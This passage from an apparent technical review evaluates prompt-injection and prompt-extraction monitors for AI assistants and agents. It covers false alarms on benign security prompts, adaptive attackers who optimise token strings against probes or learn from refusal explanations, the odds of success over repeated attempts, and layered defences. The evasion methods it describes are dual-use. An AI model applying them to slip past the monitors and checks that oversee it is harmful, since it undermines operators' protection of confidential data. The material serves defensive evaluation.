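Detectors that blocked little harmless text on one agent benchmark generally blocked little on the other, so a company can learn a good deal about false alarms by replaying harmless tasks from its own agent. The detectors' ability to catch attacks was much less consistent across benchmarks. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. BIPIA tests instructions planted in emails, tables and code answers, and PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from it. The best detector on both agent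 benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on inputs that look like tool outputs, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources he checked.

### Legitimate requests that resemble attacks

Because the factual questions in LeakGauge's main tests were so unlike attacks, Zhang and colleagues also wrote 550 hard negatives. In 280, the user pastes in text and asks for ordinary work on it, such as a summary. The other 270 use wording typical of extraction but apply it to the user's own text, for example by asking the model to split an email into numbered paragraphs without changing a word.

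They tested LeakGauge with its usual probing sentence and with an alternative stating that the user is asking for the system prompt.

| Guarded model | Probing sentence | Attacks blocked | Hard negatives blocked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Model will disclose | 83.6% | 5.6% | 0.898 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | User is asking | 89.5% | 8.9% | 0.965 |
| GLM-5.2 | Model will disclose | 84.9% | 22.2% | 0.900 |
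| GLM-5.2 | User is asking | 95.8% | 9.6% | 0.986 |

With the usual sentence on GLM-5.2, LeakGauge blocked more than a fifth of these harmless requests and missed 15% of the attacks. When the harmless requests were factual questions, the same design caught 96.6% of unseen attacks while blocking 5% of the questions. The alternative sentence separates attacks from hard negatives better on both models, but it also blocks more harmless requests on Llama.

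Shire and Kim found more severe over-blocking in general prompt-injection detectors. They assembled 1,472 legitimate prompts about subjects such as computer security and system prompts. Of these, 872 came from public datasets, and the other 600 were new prompts designed to resemble attacks. Their best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.988 and blocked only 1.2% of ordinary legitimate prompts, but it blocked 31.4% of the public security prompts and 48.1% of the new ones.

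Moving the threshold did not solve the problem of false alarms, because about a third of the security prompts scored 0.9 or higher. To keep F1 at 0.95 or above, the DeBERTa detector had to block at least 22.6% of the public security prompts on average. Vocabulary is probably part of the cause, since a simple list of suspicious words and patterns flagged 22.9% of the security prompts but caught only 3.5% of attacks. ProtectAI v2 blocked 8.3% of the public prompts, which shows that over-blocking on this scale is avoidable, but its F1 was lower, at 0.904.

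The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to train on hard negatives. When Shire and Kim added 419 of them to the training data, the DeBERTa detector's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the specially written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. Smaller sets of hard negatives gave much the same result on the public prompts, so adding more of the same kind is unlikely to help there. The natural next step would be to try hard negatives drawn from public datasets, which Shire and Kim did not do.

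The same benchmark includes disguised attacks and unfamiliar subjects. Disguises such as swapping letters for digits made little difference. The DeBERTa detector caught 98.7% of 405 disguised attacks, but the training data already contained these kinds of disguise. DistilBERT, a smaller model, made opposite errors on unfamiliar subjects. It caught only 43.5% of attacks written in programming vocabulary. In the legal domain it caught 99.2% of attacks but also blocked 25.4% of harmless texts, although this false alarm rate varied widely between training runs. The DeBERTa detector had an even higher false alarm rate on reformatted text. It blocked 81.1% of harmless security prompts after Shire and Kim wrapped them in code, surrounded them with other text or gave them an official-looking opening.

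Shire and Kim warn against treating the rates from these stress tests as forecasts. Marlow's sales staff rarely discuss prompt injection, but customers who contact a software company's help desk might discuss it every day.

### Confident mistakes

*Confidently Wrong* tests how well a fixed threshold works when the attacks change. The study set each detector's threshold to block 1% of the legitimate prompts in a dataset of direct injections, then applied the same threshold to jailbreaks and to instructions planted in documents. Three of the detectors are released classifiers, and the fourth is Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model acting as a judge. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed, and the last row shows the share of harmless documents each one blocked.

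| | ProtectAI v2 | PromptGuard 2 (86M) | PromptGuard 2 (22M) | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Planted scams and misinformation | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Planted changes of task | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| *Harmless documents blocked* | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

Every detector struggled with planted instructions that make the model do something the user did not ask for, such as translating or encoding its answer, but contain nothing that looks harmful. An instruction to copy a record into an email could look just as innocent, although the study did not test data extraction. The classifiers missed effective attacks as well as weak ones. When the researcher ran the planted attacks on two unprotected models, about two in five succeeded, with no clear difference between those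 the classifiers had missed and those they had caught.

The study also measures how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack. If p is the probability of attack that a detector assigns to a message, the severity S is the average of 1 − p over all missed attacks. S was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. High values were partly guaranteed, because a missed attack scores below the threshold by definition and the classifiers' thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. But the missed attacks had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.007, so a company could not catch them by sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

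A standard calibration check can overlook this. Calibration means scores match observed frequencies, so about one in ten messages scored 0.1 is an attack. On the planted scams and misinformation, the larger PromptGuard 2 had an average calibration error of 0.06 over all messages, but 0.91 over the attacks alone. The overall error was low because harmless documents, which correctly received low scores, outnumbered attacks thirteen to one.

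Resetting the threshold would not fix the classifiers. When *Confidently Wrong* reset it to block 1% of the harmless documents, the classifiers missed between 96% and 100% of the planted changes of task. The judge blocked almost no harmless documents and had an AUROC of 0.909 on the same attacks, so a lower threshold should catch more of them. But MTK's results suggest that AUROC is not a reliable way to estimate how many more.

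### One attack in a thousand requests

Most of these test sets contain a far larger share of attacks than a company is likely to see. Suppose Marlow's staff send 100,000 messages, of which one in 1,000 is an attack, and its monitor matches LeakGauge's result on LeakDojo of 96.3% recall at a 5% false positive rate.

| | Attacks | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 96 | 4,995 | 5,091 |
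| Passed | 4 | 94,905 | 94,909 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about 1.9% of the blocked messages are attacks. In general, if π is the share of messages that are attacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The same monitor would have a precision of 95% on a test set that is half attacks, and 68% on a public service where one message in ten is an attack. For half of Marlow's blocked messages to be attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% with no loss of recall. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, Marlow would have to run the monitor on about 3,000 legitimate requests without a false alarm.

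Whether 1.9% is acceptable depends on how much a false block and a leak each cost. Marlow's monitor blocks about 52 legitimate messages for every attack it stops. If 30% of attacks would have leaked the price, as in Marlow's earlier trial, and the monitor catches the same share of those as of all attacks, it blocks about 173 legitimate messages for each leak it prevents. At two pounds of staff time per false block, the monitor pays for itself if a leak would cost the company more than about 346 pounds. Revealing the largest customer's price could easily cost more than that.

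The calculation works in Marlow's favour because a blocked salesperson only has to rephrase the question or ask a manager. It would be very different if every block locked the salesperson's account or alerted a security officer, who would have to investigate 52 false alarms for each real attack and might well stop reading the alerts.

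## Attackers who respond to the monitor

Marlow's held-out test measures how well its monitor handles attacks it was not trained on. But the people who wrote those attacks weren't trying to beat Marlow's monitor, and most of them had never heard of it. A real attacker can see which messages get through and adjust the next one, so a held-out list of attacks doesn't measure how well the monitor handles attackers who adapt to it.

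A monitor that blocks 95% of the held-out attacks has a high average score, but an attacker who works out what the missed 5% have in common can send only attacks of that kind. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated twelve published defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

### Four levels of attacker knowledge

| Attacker | What they know | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
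| Uses a fixed list | Nothing about this monitor | Send attacks written in advance |
| Adapts to responses | The replies and refusals they receive | Change the next message after each one |
| Knows the design | Also how the monitor works, such as its model or rules | Aim at cases the design handles badly |
| Reads the scores | Also the risk score of any message they try | Search for messages that score below the threshold |

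An attacker at the last level usually needs a copy of the monitor. A copy is hard to get if the company built the monitor itself, but easy if the company downloaded it, because the attacker can download it too and practise in private. A company that relies on a publicly released monitor should probably assume that some attackers can see the monitor's scores.

### AdvGuard inside two attack loops

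Nayan and colleagues used AdvGuard to screen every message that two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, sent to a guarded model. AdvGuard looks for clusters of similar messages in a session. Each blocked message received the same short denial. The table gives the range of scores across both attacks and four guarded models.

| Measure of leakage | No monitor | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.73–0.95 | 0.00–0.01 |
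| Substring match | 0.74–0.98 | 0.01–0.09 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.81–0.99 | 0.02–0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.91–0.98 | 0.12–0.52 |

The attacks worked very well without a monitor, so weak attacks don't explain the low scores with AdvGuard. AdvGuard's worst result was against LeakAgent on Qwen 2.5, where 9% of attempts recovered the whole prompt and the ROUGE-L score of 0.52 suggests that others recovered parts of it. PromptKeeper, a defence that can read the protected prompt and the replies, kept exact and substring matches at or below 0.03. AdvGuard came fairly close while reading only the user's messages.

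But these attackers were apparently not trying to avoid AdvGuard. Nayan and colleagues used the released versions of both attacks with their default settings. Both attacks try to extract more of the guarded model's prompt, and that goal doesn't reward making their messages less alike. A fixed denial also gives an attack little to learn from, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt get the same answer. Once AdvGuard identifies an attack, it blocks the rest of the session, so adapting within that session no longer helps.

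An attacker who knew the design would try to keep clusters from forming. Nayan and colleagues argue that paraphrasing heavily or spreading messages over several identities would slow extraction, because extraction usually takes repeated refinement. This is plausible for attacks like PLeak, but they did not test it, and their threat model excludes attackers who work together across accounts.

AdvGuard's ablation results give some idea of what would happen if an attacker avoided clusters. With only its text classifier, AdvGuard caught 69% of attack messages mixed into real conversations, compared with 100% for the full system. The text classifier alone caught at least 95% on other collections, which contained many direct requests for hidden instructions. An attacker who avoided both clusters and direct requests would therefore face a much weaker monitor than the leakage scores suggest.

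### Persona Guardrail and informed attackers

Knowing a monitor's design helps attackers less if the monitor doesn't depend on recognising attacks. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that the ride-hailing company Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. The monitor receives a list of the kinds of request an agent should handle and blocks everything else. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, decides whether to block each user message and each reply.

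On the team's own benchmark, a judge with only a general description of the agent wrongly approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. With a refined list of allowed requests, this fell to 4.7%, and the false-positive rate stayed at about 3.6%. With a list of forbidden requests, the judge wrongly approved 49.0%, mainly because it let through harmless requests that had nothing to do with the agent's job. It still caught 87.2% of the attacks, compared with 97.0% when it used the list of allowed requests.

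Pal and colleagues also tested the monitor against six language models acting as attackers. They gave the attackers one of three levels of information: the general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure, or the full text of the lists of allowed requests. An attacker whose first attempt failed could try again over several turns.

The lists helped attackers most, but the monitor still blocked more than 85% of attacks by the most capable model with access to the lists, and at least 90% in every other scenario. Attackers who already knew that a monitor was present gained no further advantage from knowing which model made the decisions.

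Pal and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker would get hold of the lists. But a list of allowed requests mostly describes what an agent is for, which regular users already know. Marlow's sales staff could write most of their assistant's list from memory. Price checks would be on it, so this kind of monitor would probably allow the series of price checks that reveals what Halden pays.

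The 85% figure is also hard to interpret. The paper gives no sample size or false-positive rate for this test, and it doesn't make clear whether the 85% applies to single messages or whole conversations. If it applies to single messages, an attacker with several turns would get through more often.

The attacking models also refused to write 17% to 71% of the first-turn attacks, because their developers had trained them to refuse such requests. A human attacker would not refuse to write them. If the test counted these refusals as blocked attacks, the monitor's real block rate is lower than reported.

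### Optimising against LeakGauge

Zhang and colleagues tested LeakGauge against an attacker with the highest level of knowledge. The attacker could read LeakGauge's output and had a full copy of the guarded model, Llama-3.1-8B. An automated search started from attacks with unseen templates and system prompts, added a string of 20 tokens to each attack, and improved the string over 300 rounds.

In the simplest version, the search only tried to make the model reproduce its system prompt. In the others, it also tried to lower the scores of one or two probes, each made up of a disclosure sentence and its scoring network. When Zhang and colleagues deployed two probes, the monitor blocked a message if either flagged it.

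| Probes the attacker targets | Probes deployed | Undefended leak rate | Leak recall | Residual leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | First | 46.9% | 78.2% | 10.2% |
| First | First | 29.9% | 8.0% | 27.5% |
| First | First and second | 29.9% | 97.6% | 0.7% |
| First and second | First and second | 24.0% | 75.5% | 5.9% |

The second row is the most worrying. LeakGauge had an AUROC of 0.975 on the same model with unseen templates and prompts, but an attacker who optimised against it got 92% of the successful leaks past it.

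Evading the monitor made the attack weaker. The undefended leak rate fell from 46.9% to 29.9% when the search also had to avoid one probe, and to 24.0% when it had to avoid two. Strings that keep LeakGauge's score low are evidently worse at extracting the prompt, which fits the earlier evidence that the score is connected to something inside the model that affects leaking. Evasion still benefits the attacker, because avoiding one probe reduced undefended leaks by about a third but almost tripled the residual leak rate.

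A second probe that the attacker didn't know about cut the residual leak rate to 0.7%. That figure depends on the second probe remaining secret, so 5.9% is a safer basis for planning. The 5.9% rate is lower than the 10.2% for an attacker who ignored the monitor, but that attacker faced only one probe. Zhang and colleagues did not test such an attacker against two probes, so the table doesn't show how much the second probe helps against ordinary attacks.

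They also don't report a false-positive rate for this experiment. Blocking a request whenever either probe flags it can't lower the rate and will usually raise it. If each probe blocked 5% of legitimate requests, the pair would block between 5% and 10%.

In one respect the test was harder on LeakGauge than a real attack would be. The search scored each string by how well it made the model reproduce the protected prompt, so it needed the text that a real attacker is trying to obtain. A real attacker would have to develop strings on other prompts and hope they worked on the protected one. On the other hand, a determined attacker could use more than 20 tokens or 300 rounds, and the test did not count leaks with LCS recall below 0.5. Zhang and colleagues accept that the test does not establish robustness against attackers who can adapt without restriction.

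### What a refusal tells the attacker

Most attackers can learn from a monitor's refusals even though they can't see its scores. Suppose Marlow's monitor blocks a reply and displays the reason, which is that the reply contained Halden's price. The salesperson then knows that the assistant would have disclosed the price, and that the next attempt only has to get it past the monitor in another form.

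Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, studied this problem in agents. Their monitor, FORK, is a language model that checks each tool call and reply before it takes effect. When it rejects one, both the agent and the attacker can read the message it adds to the conversation.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by 100 euros, but an attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a new account. The monitor rejects the payment and can explain itself in three ways:

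- It can say only that the request can't go ahead. The attacker learns very little, but the agent gives up and the rent stays wrong.
- It can say that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records. The agent then looks for a second record, and the attacker forges one.
- It can describe the previous rent payment and point out that the user's request covers the amount but not the recipient. The agent corrects the payment, and the attacker learns of no condition that a false claim could satisfy.

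The third message is possible because the monitor has a copy of the user's request that the attacker can't alter. Only that request and the operator's settings can authorise a new action. Text from a web page or tool can supply facts, such as the new rent, but can't authorise a new action.

### How FORK trains against a moving attacker

Training adds a library of short written rules to FORK's fixed basic instructions, without changing any model's weights. Some rules concern whether to approve an action, and others concern what to say after rejecting one. The attacker builds its own library, and both libraries start empty.

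Each training episode pairs a harmless task with a harmful one in the same simulated setting, with the same tools. In the rent example, both tasks involve changing a scheduled payment. The monitor therefore can't do well by blocking all payments or treating any mention of a payment as suspicious. Man and colleagues wrote 65 such pairs.

The attacker makes five attempts at each harmful task and can use the monitor's messages from earlier attempts. A program then checks what changed in the simulated setting, so neither side gets credit for a false claim of success.

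The attacker and the monitor take turns updating their libraries, four times each. For each update, a language model reviews the episodes and proposes new rules. It receives only what a real attacker could observe when it updates the attacker's library, but for the monitor's library it also receives the monitor's private reasoning and a record of which messages the attacker later exploited.

If the monitor trained only against the latest attacker, it might forget how to stop earlier ones. FORK therefore keeps every past version of both sides and chooses opponents from among them. Let M_ij be the share of harmful tasks that attacker version i completes against monitor version j. A mixture x gives the probability of choosing each attacker version, and a mixture y does the same for the monitor versions. FORK solves for

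x\* = the x that maximises min over y of xᵀMy

y\* = the y that minimises max over x of xᵀMy

where xᵀMy is the average success rate when the two mixtures meet. Suppose there are two versions of each:

| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 60% | 20% |
| Attacker B | 30% | 50% |

If A is the latest attacker and monitor 2 is the latest monitor, training only against A would seem a waste of time, since monitor 2 already handles it well. Training only against B could bring back the weakness of monitor 1. The solution is to use A one third of the time and B two thirds, so that attacks succeed 40% of the time on average against either monitor. FORK also gives every past version a small chance of being picked, so that none disappears from training.

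One rule from this process covers confidential lists, such as a company's approved payment destinations. The monitor may say that the destination the user named is not approved, but it must not name or count the approved ones. It also must not confirm or deny other candidates, because repeated denials would eventually reveal the list. This is the same kind of leak as the series of price checks at Marlow.

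### Training results and held-out results

Man and colleagues ran every attacker version against every monitor version on the 65 training pairs. Average attack success, the share of harmful tasks completed, fell from 51.0% against the untrained monitor to 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. Later updates did not lower it further, so they deployed the second. These figures come from the training tasks, so they don't show how FORK handles new attacks. They are also coarse, since one pair accounts for about 1.5 percentage points.

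The held-out tests used tasks from published benchmarks and a different attacking model. The next table shows average attack success across three agents, with the monitor running on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Test | Does the attacker adapt? | No monitor | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORK-World, honest user | Yes | 78.4% | 14.1% |
| FORK-World, attacker is the user | Yes | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| STAC | In the final turns | 90.7% | 11.5% |
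| MT-AgentRisk | No | 70.6% | 9.1% |

FORK-World, the team's own benchmark, takes 677 published scenarios and replaces their fixed attacks with an attacker that reads every refusal. Even with the best of the three rival monitors, 55.0% of attacks on this benchmark succeeded when the user was honest. With FORK, agents completed 87.1% of the users' tasks when no attacker was present, almost the same as without a monitor.

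MT-AgentRisk is a good test of how the monitor handles new settings and tasks, since none of those it uses appeared in training. But its attacks are fixed, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor handles attackers who respond to it.

The second row is the most relevant to Marlow, whose salespeople are the potential attackers. There, FORK has no trusted request to compare an action with, and more than a quarter of the attacks succeeded. All four tests cover harmful actions in general, including redirected payments and unwanted calendar entries, not just data theft. A monitor that is good at stopping a payment may be worse at noticing that a reply gives away a price.

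Man and colleagues tested several variants on FORK-World with honest users to see how much of the improvement comes from training against an attacker that adapts. The agent was Qwen3-Next-80B, and the monitor was the smaller Qwen3-32B.

| Monitor | Attack success | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Untrained, fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Untrained, explains refusals | 39.3% | 60.1% |
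| Trained with an attacker who can't read the messages | 39.5% | 61.9% |
| Trained with an attacker who never improves | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| Trained against the latest opponent only | 36.2% | 67.5% |
| Full FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Most of the protection was there before any training. An untrained monitor with a fixed refusal cut attack success from 95.0% to 30.3%, slightly better than full FORK. When the untrained monitor explained its refusals, attack success rose by nine points because the attacker could use the explanations. Training reversed most of that increase and let the agent finish more of the users' tasks.

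The pattern was the same with Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor. Attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time with an untrained monitor and a fixed refusal, and 22.1% of the time with full FORK, but the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. Training against a changing attacker therefore mainly made FORK more useful rather than more secure. A company that doesn't mind unhelpful refusals could get nearly the same security from an untrained monitor with a fixed refusal.

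The smaller differences in the table may not be reliable, since each trained variant comes from a single training run. The attacker in FORK-World adapted to the monitor's messages, but it couldn't read FORK's rules or practise against a private copy. Man and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with these advantages might find other weaknesses.

### Static tests that nearly every attack fails

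FORK's results also show what can go wrong when a company compares monitors on a fixed list of attacks. Man and colleagues replayed the fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of instructions planted in the text that agents read. The table shows attack success for a strong agent and a weaker one, on AgentDojo and on FORK-World with honest users.

| Monitor | Sonnet 4.5, AgentDojo | Sonnet 4.5, FORK-World | Qwen3-Next, AgentDojo | Qwen3-Next, FORK-World |
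|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 66.3% | 32.7% | 95.0% |
| LlamaGuard | 0.1% | 65.1% | 31.9% | 92.7% |
| ToolShield | 0.1% | 50.1% | 14.3% | 90.1% |
| TS-Guard | 0.0% | 47.9% | 5.3% | 54.6% |
| FORK | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 22.1% |

With Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, only 0.1% of AgentDojo attacks succeed even without a monitor. A monitor can at most reduce that to zero, so the test can't distinguish FORK from LlamaGuard, which hardly helped on FORK-World. A vendor could truthfully advertise that attacks on an agent with its monitor succeed only 0.1% of the time, even if the monitor contributed nothing.

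The same attacks are more informative with Qwen3-Next, which is easier to manipulate. With this model, AgentDojo ranks the four monitors in the same order as FORK-World but greatly overstates how well they work. With TS-Guard, for example, attacks succeeded 5.3% of the time on AgentDojo and 54.6% of the time on FORK-World.

Adaptation is probably not the only reason for this gap. In FORK-World, the attacker can also rewrite the user's message before the agent reads it, and only one of its five attempts at each scenario has to succeed, whereas AgentDojo's attacks get one attempt. To isolate the effect of adaptation, an evaluator would have to keep the attacker's access and number of attempts the same and vary only whether it can read the responses.

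A saturated test can still reveal false alarms. With Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and no attacker, TS-Guard reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 87.6% to 78.4%.

### Other work that trains both sides

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains attackers and defenders by changing their weights instead of writing rules. Each side consists of four variants of one language model. In the main experiments, attackers hide weaknesses in program code and defenders review it. An attacker earns a reward only if either the code passes its tests and a real exploit works, or the code is sound and a defender wrongly objects to it. The second condition produces hard negatives automatically and serves much the same purpose as FORK's pairs of tasks.

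Pahwa and colleagues also note that in this kind of training, a defender's score can rise either because the defender has improved or because the attacker has stopped improving. They measure progress against an outside attacker and against older opponents to distinguish the two. To keep the attackers varied, they replace the weakest variant every 50 rounds, whereas FORK relies on its archive of past versions.

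The same method reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 36.0% to 4.6%, compared with 8.9% for WildGuard, an existing guard model. The experiments did not include data extraction.

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) includes one experiment on data extraction, adapted from the Gandalf password game, with GPT-4o-mini holding the password. Another language model wrote the attackers and defenders as short programs. The attackers learned to beat six of the game's seven levels of defence, but none beat the seventh, which combines the checks on inputs and outputs from earlier levels.

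Dharna and colleagues then had the language model write new defenders, which had to stop attackers and still answer harmless questions correctly. Within ten rounds, the model produced defenders that stopped all 18 attackers chosen for the test. Even a version of the method that received no feedback on its results did this.

They take this as a sign that defence is easier than attack in this game. But the experiment used 18 fixed attackers and added no new ones to respond to the new defenders. It shows that a language model can quickly patch known weaknesses, but not how long the patches would last against an attacker who keeps trying.

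## Repeated attempts and combined monitors

An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed than one who tries once. Marlow therefore needs to know how often a salesperson would get the price in a whole session, and it can't calculate that from the success rate per attempt.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success, meaning that it leaks protected data and passes the monitor, and that attempts don't affect each other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

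1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, this comes to 63% after 100 attempts.

Now suppose that one attacker in 100 knows a trick that always works and the other 99 have no chance. A test with one attempt per attacker again gives a success rate of 1%, but further attempts do not raise it. The table also includes a case between these two.

| Attackers | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
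| All succeed on 1% of attempts | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| One in ten succeeds on 10% of attempts, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| One in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

When p varies, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the values of p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this average to explain results from repeated jailbreak attempts. On each harmful prompt studied, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all prompts, it usually shrank much more slowly, because some prompts almost never worked and came to dominate the average.

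Published results on prompt injection show how far off the simple formula can be. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the other two from Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Formula |
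|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula is nearly right for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts but badly wrong after 100, presumably because attacks had already succeeded in the easy cases and only the hard ones remained. The Opus 4.6 figures are for the model without extra safeguards. With the safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without the safeguards.

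For a given average p, the formula gives the highest possible success rate as long as attempts don't improve. In Marlow's earlier trial, 6% of attempts leaked the price and passed the monitor. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, or higher if attackers learn from refusals.

An evaluator can narrow this range by repeating attempts on each target. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do so for jailbreaks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They make n attempts at each harmful request and fit a curve, called a Beta distribution, to the spread of success rates. If F(n) is the share of requests on which all n attempts failed, they predict the share for a larger number N as

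F(N) ≈ F(n) × (n / N)^α

The fitted number α is small when many requests are very hard to jailbreak, and extra attempts then raise the attacker's success rate slowly. With 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found that one attack against GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on the first attempt but stronger by the fifteenth.

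However, the method assumes that attempts at the same request are independent. They aren't when a person studies each reply before writing the next message, so measuring that kind of session requires human testers.

### The Gandalf study

Pfister and colleagues ran a randomised version of their password game in October and November 2024. Players had to extract the password from the model's system prompt to reach the next level.

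| Level | Defence |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | A short instruction not to reveal the password |
| C1 | B, plus a text search for the password in replies and for suspicious words in messages |
| C2 | B, plus a judge model that reads the message and the reply |
| C3 | A long, detailed instruction |
| D | The defences from C1, C2 and C3 combined |

The researchers randomly assigned each player an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and an application (a general assistant, a summariser or a chatbot limited to one subject). They also randomised the order of the three C levels. Each level came with a hint about its defence. The researchers collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

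In this study, a session is one player's attempts at one level. Pfister and colleagues define three measures:

- The attacker failure rate is the share of attackers' sessions in which no attack succeeds.
- The session completion rate is the share of legitimate users' sessions in which no request is blocked.
- Attacks per exploit is the average number of attempts in the sessions where an attacker succeeded.

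The attacker failure rate counts a player who gave up after two attempts the same as one who failed 200 times. Attacks per exploit leaves out everyone who failed. It was only 2.0 against the combined defence on the summariser with GPT-4o-mini, although 83% of sessions failed. On the general assistant with GPT-4, 78% of sessions failed and the successful ones took 86.6 attempts on average. A company would need both measures to tell these cases apart.

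The paper reports that, of the players who reached the combined defence (level D), 2.9% beat it on the general assistant, 6.3% on the summariser and 6.4% on the single-subject chatbot. These figures don't fit well with the attacker failure rates for the same level, which range from 58% to 100% and so imply success in up to 42% of sessions. The low percentages equal the share of all players who beat level D divided by the share who beat all three C levels, so they may include players who reached level D but never tried it. If so, they understate how often a serious attempt succeeded.

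The failure rates are also hard to compare across levels, because only players who had beaten the earlier levels reached the later ones. With GPT-3.5 as a general assistant, 21% of sessions failed at level B but only 15% at C2, which has the same instruction plus a judge. The judge is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the rate probably fell because weaker players never got past B. Comparisons among the three C levels are fairer because their order was random.

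To measure how often the combined defence wrongly blocks legitimate users, Pfister and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and 60 borderline ones, which they wrote to resemble attacks. The table shows the share of each set that it blocked.

| Guarded model | Ordinary prompts | Borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

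With one request per session, the session completion rate on GPT-4 is therefore 98.1% or 73.7%, depending on which prompts represent users' requests. The borderline figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for GPT-4's false-positive rate is 15.5% to 39.7%), but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

Completion rates also don't measure harm other than blocked prompts. The long instruction in C3 blocked hardly any ordinary prompts on GPT-4, but it cut the median reply length by about 15%.

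All three guarded models are now old, and Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that extracting a password is a narrow task. A company trying to protect a document store would learn little from the exact percentages. The players also risked nothing by failing, while a salesperson at Marlow might worry about being caught.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a more recent competition with newer models, in which 464 people produced 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 chats, a rate of 3.2%. We can learn less about sessions from this competition, because the totals don't show whether most participants succeeded occasionally or a few experts succeeded often.

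### Blocking when any monitor flags a message

The combined defence in Gandalf blocked a message if any of its checks flagged it. Under this rule, an attack gets through only if every monitor misses it, so a second monitor helps only if it catches attacks the first one misses.

Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of attacks that two monitors miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both miss exactly the same attacks. The share that both miss is

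m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) use this formula in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* to examine the common assumption that different safeguards fail independently. Suppose Marlow has two monitors that each miss 20% of attacks and block 5% of legitimate requests. The table applies the formula to both missed attacks and false alarms.

| Correlation | Attacks that both miss | Legitimate requests blocked by either |
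|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |

The ideal pair of monitors would miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same legitimate requests. A second copy of the same monitor would add nothing, and a second monitor built on the same model may not add much. Pfister and colleagues think the judge in C2 was weaker than they expected partly because it was always the same model as the one it guarded.

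To measure overlap, they took the last prompt from each session at the C levels of two applications, left out any that the short instruction alone could stop, and sent the rest to all three C defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks were blocked by all three. The next table compares two ways of combining the defences, using the borderline prompts as legitimate requests.

| Rule | Attacks blocked | Borderline requests blocked |
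|---|---|---|
| Block if any defence flags the message | 87% | 38% |
| Block only if all three do | 15% | 1% |

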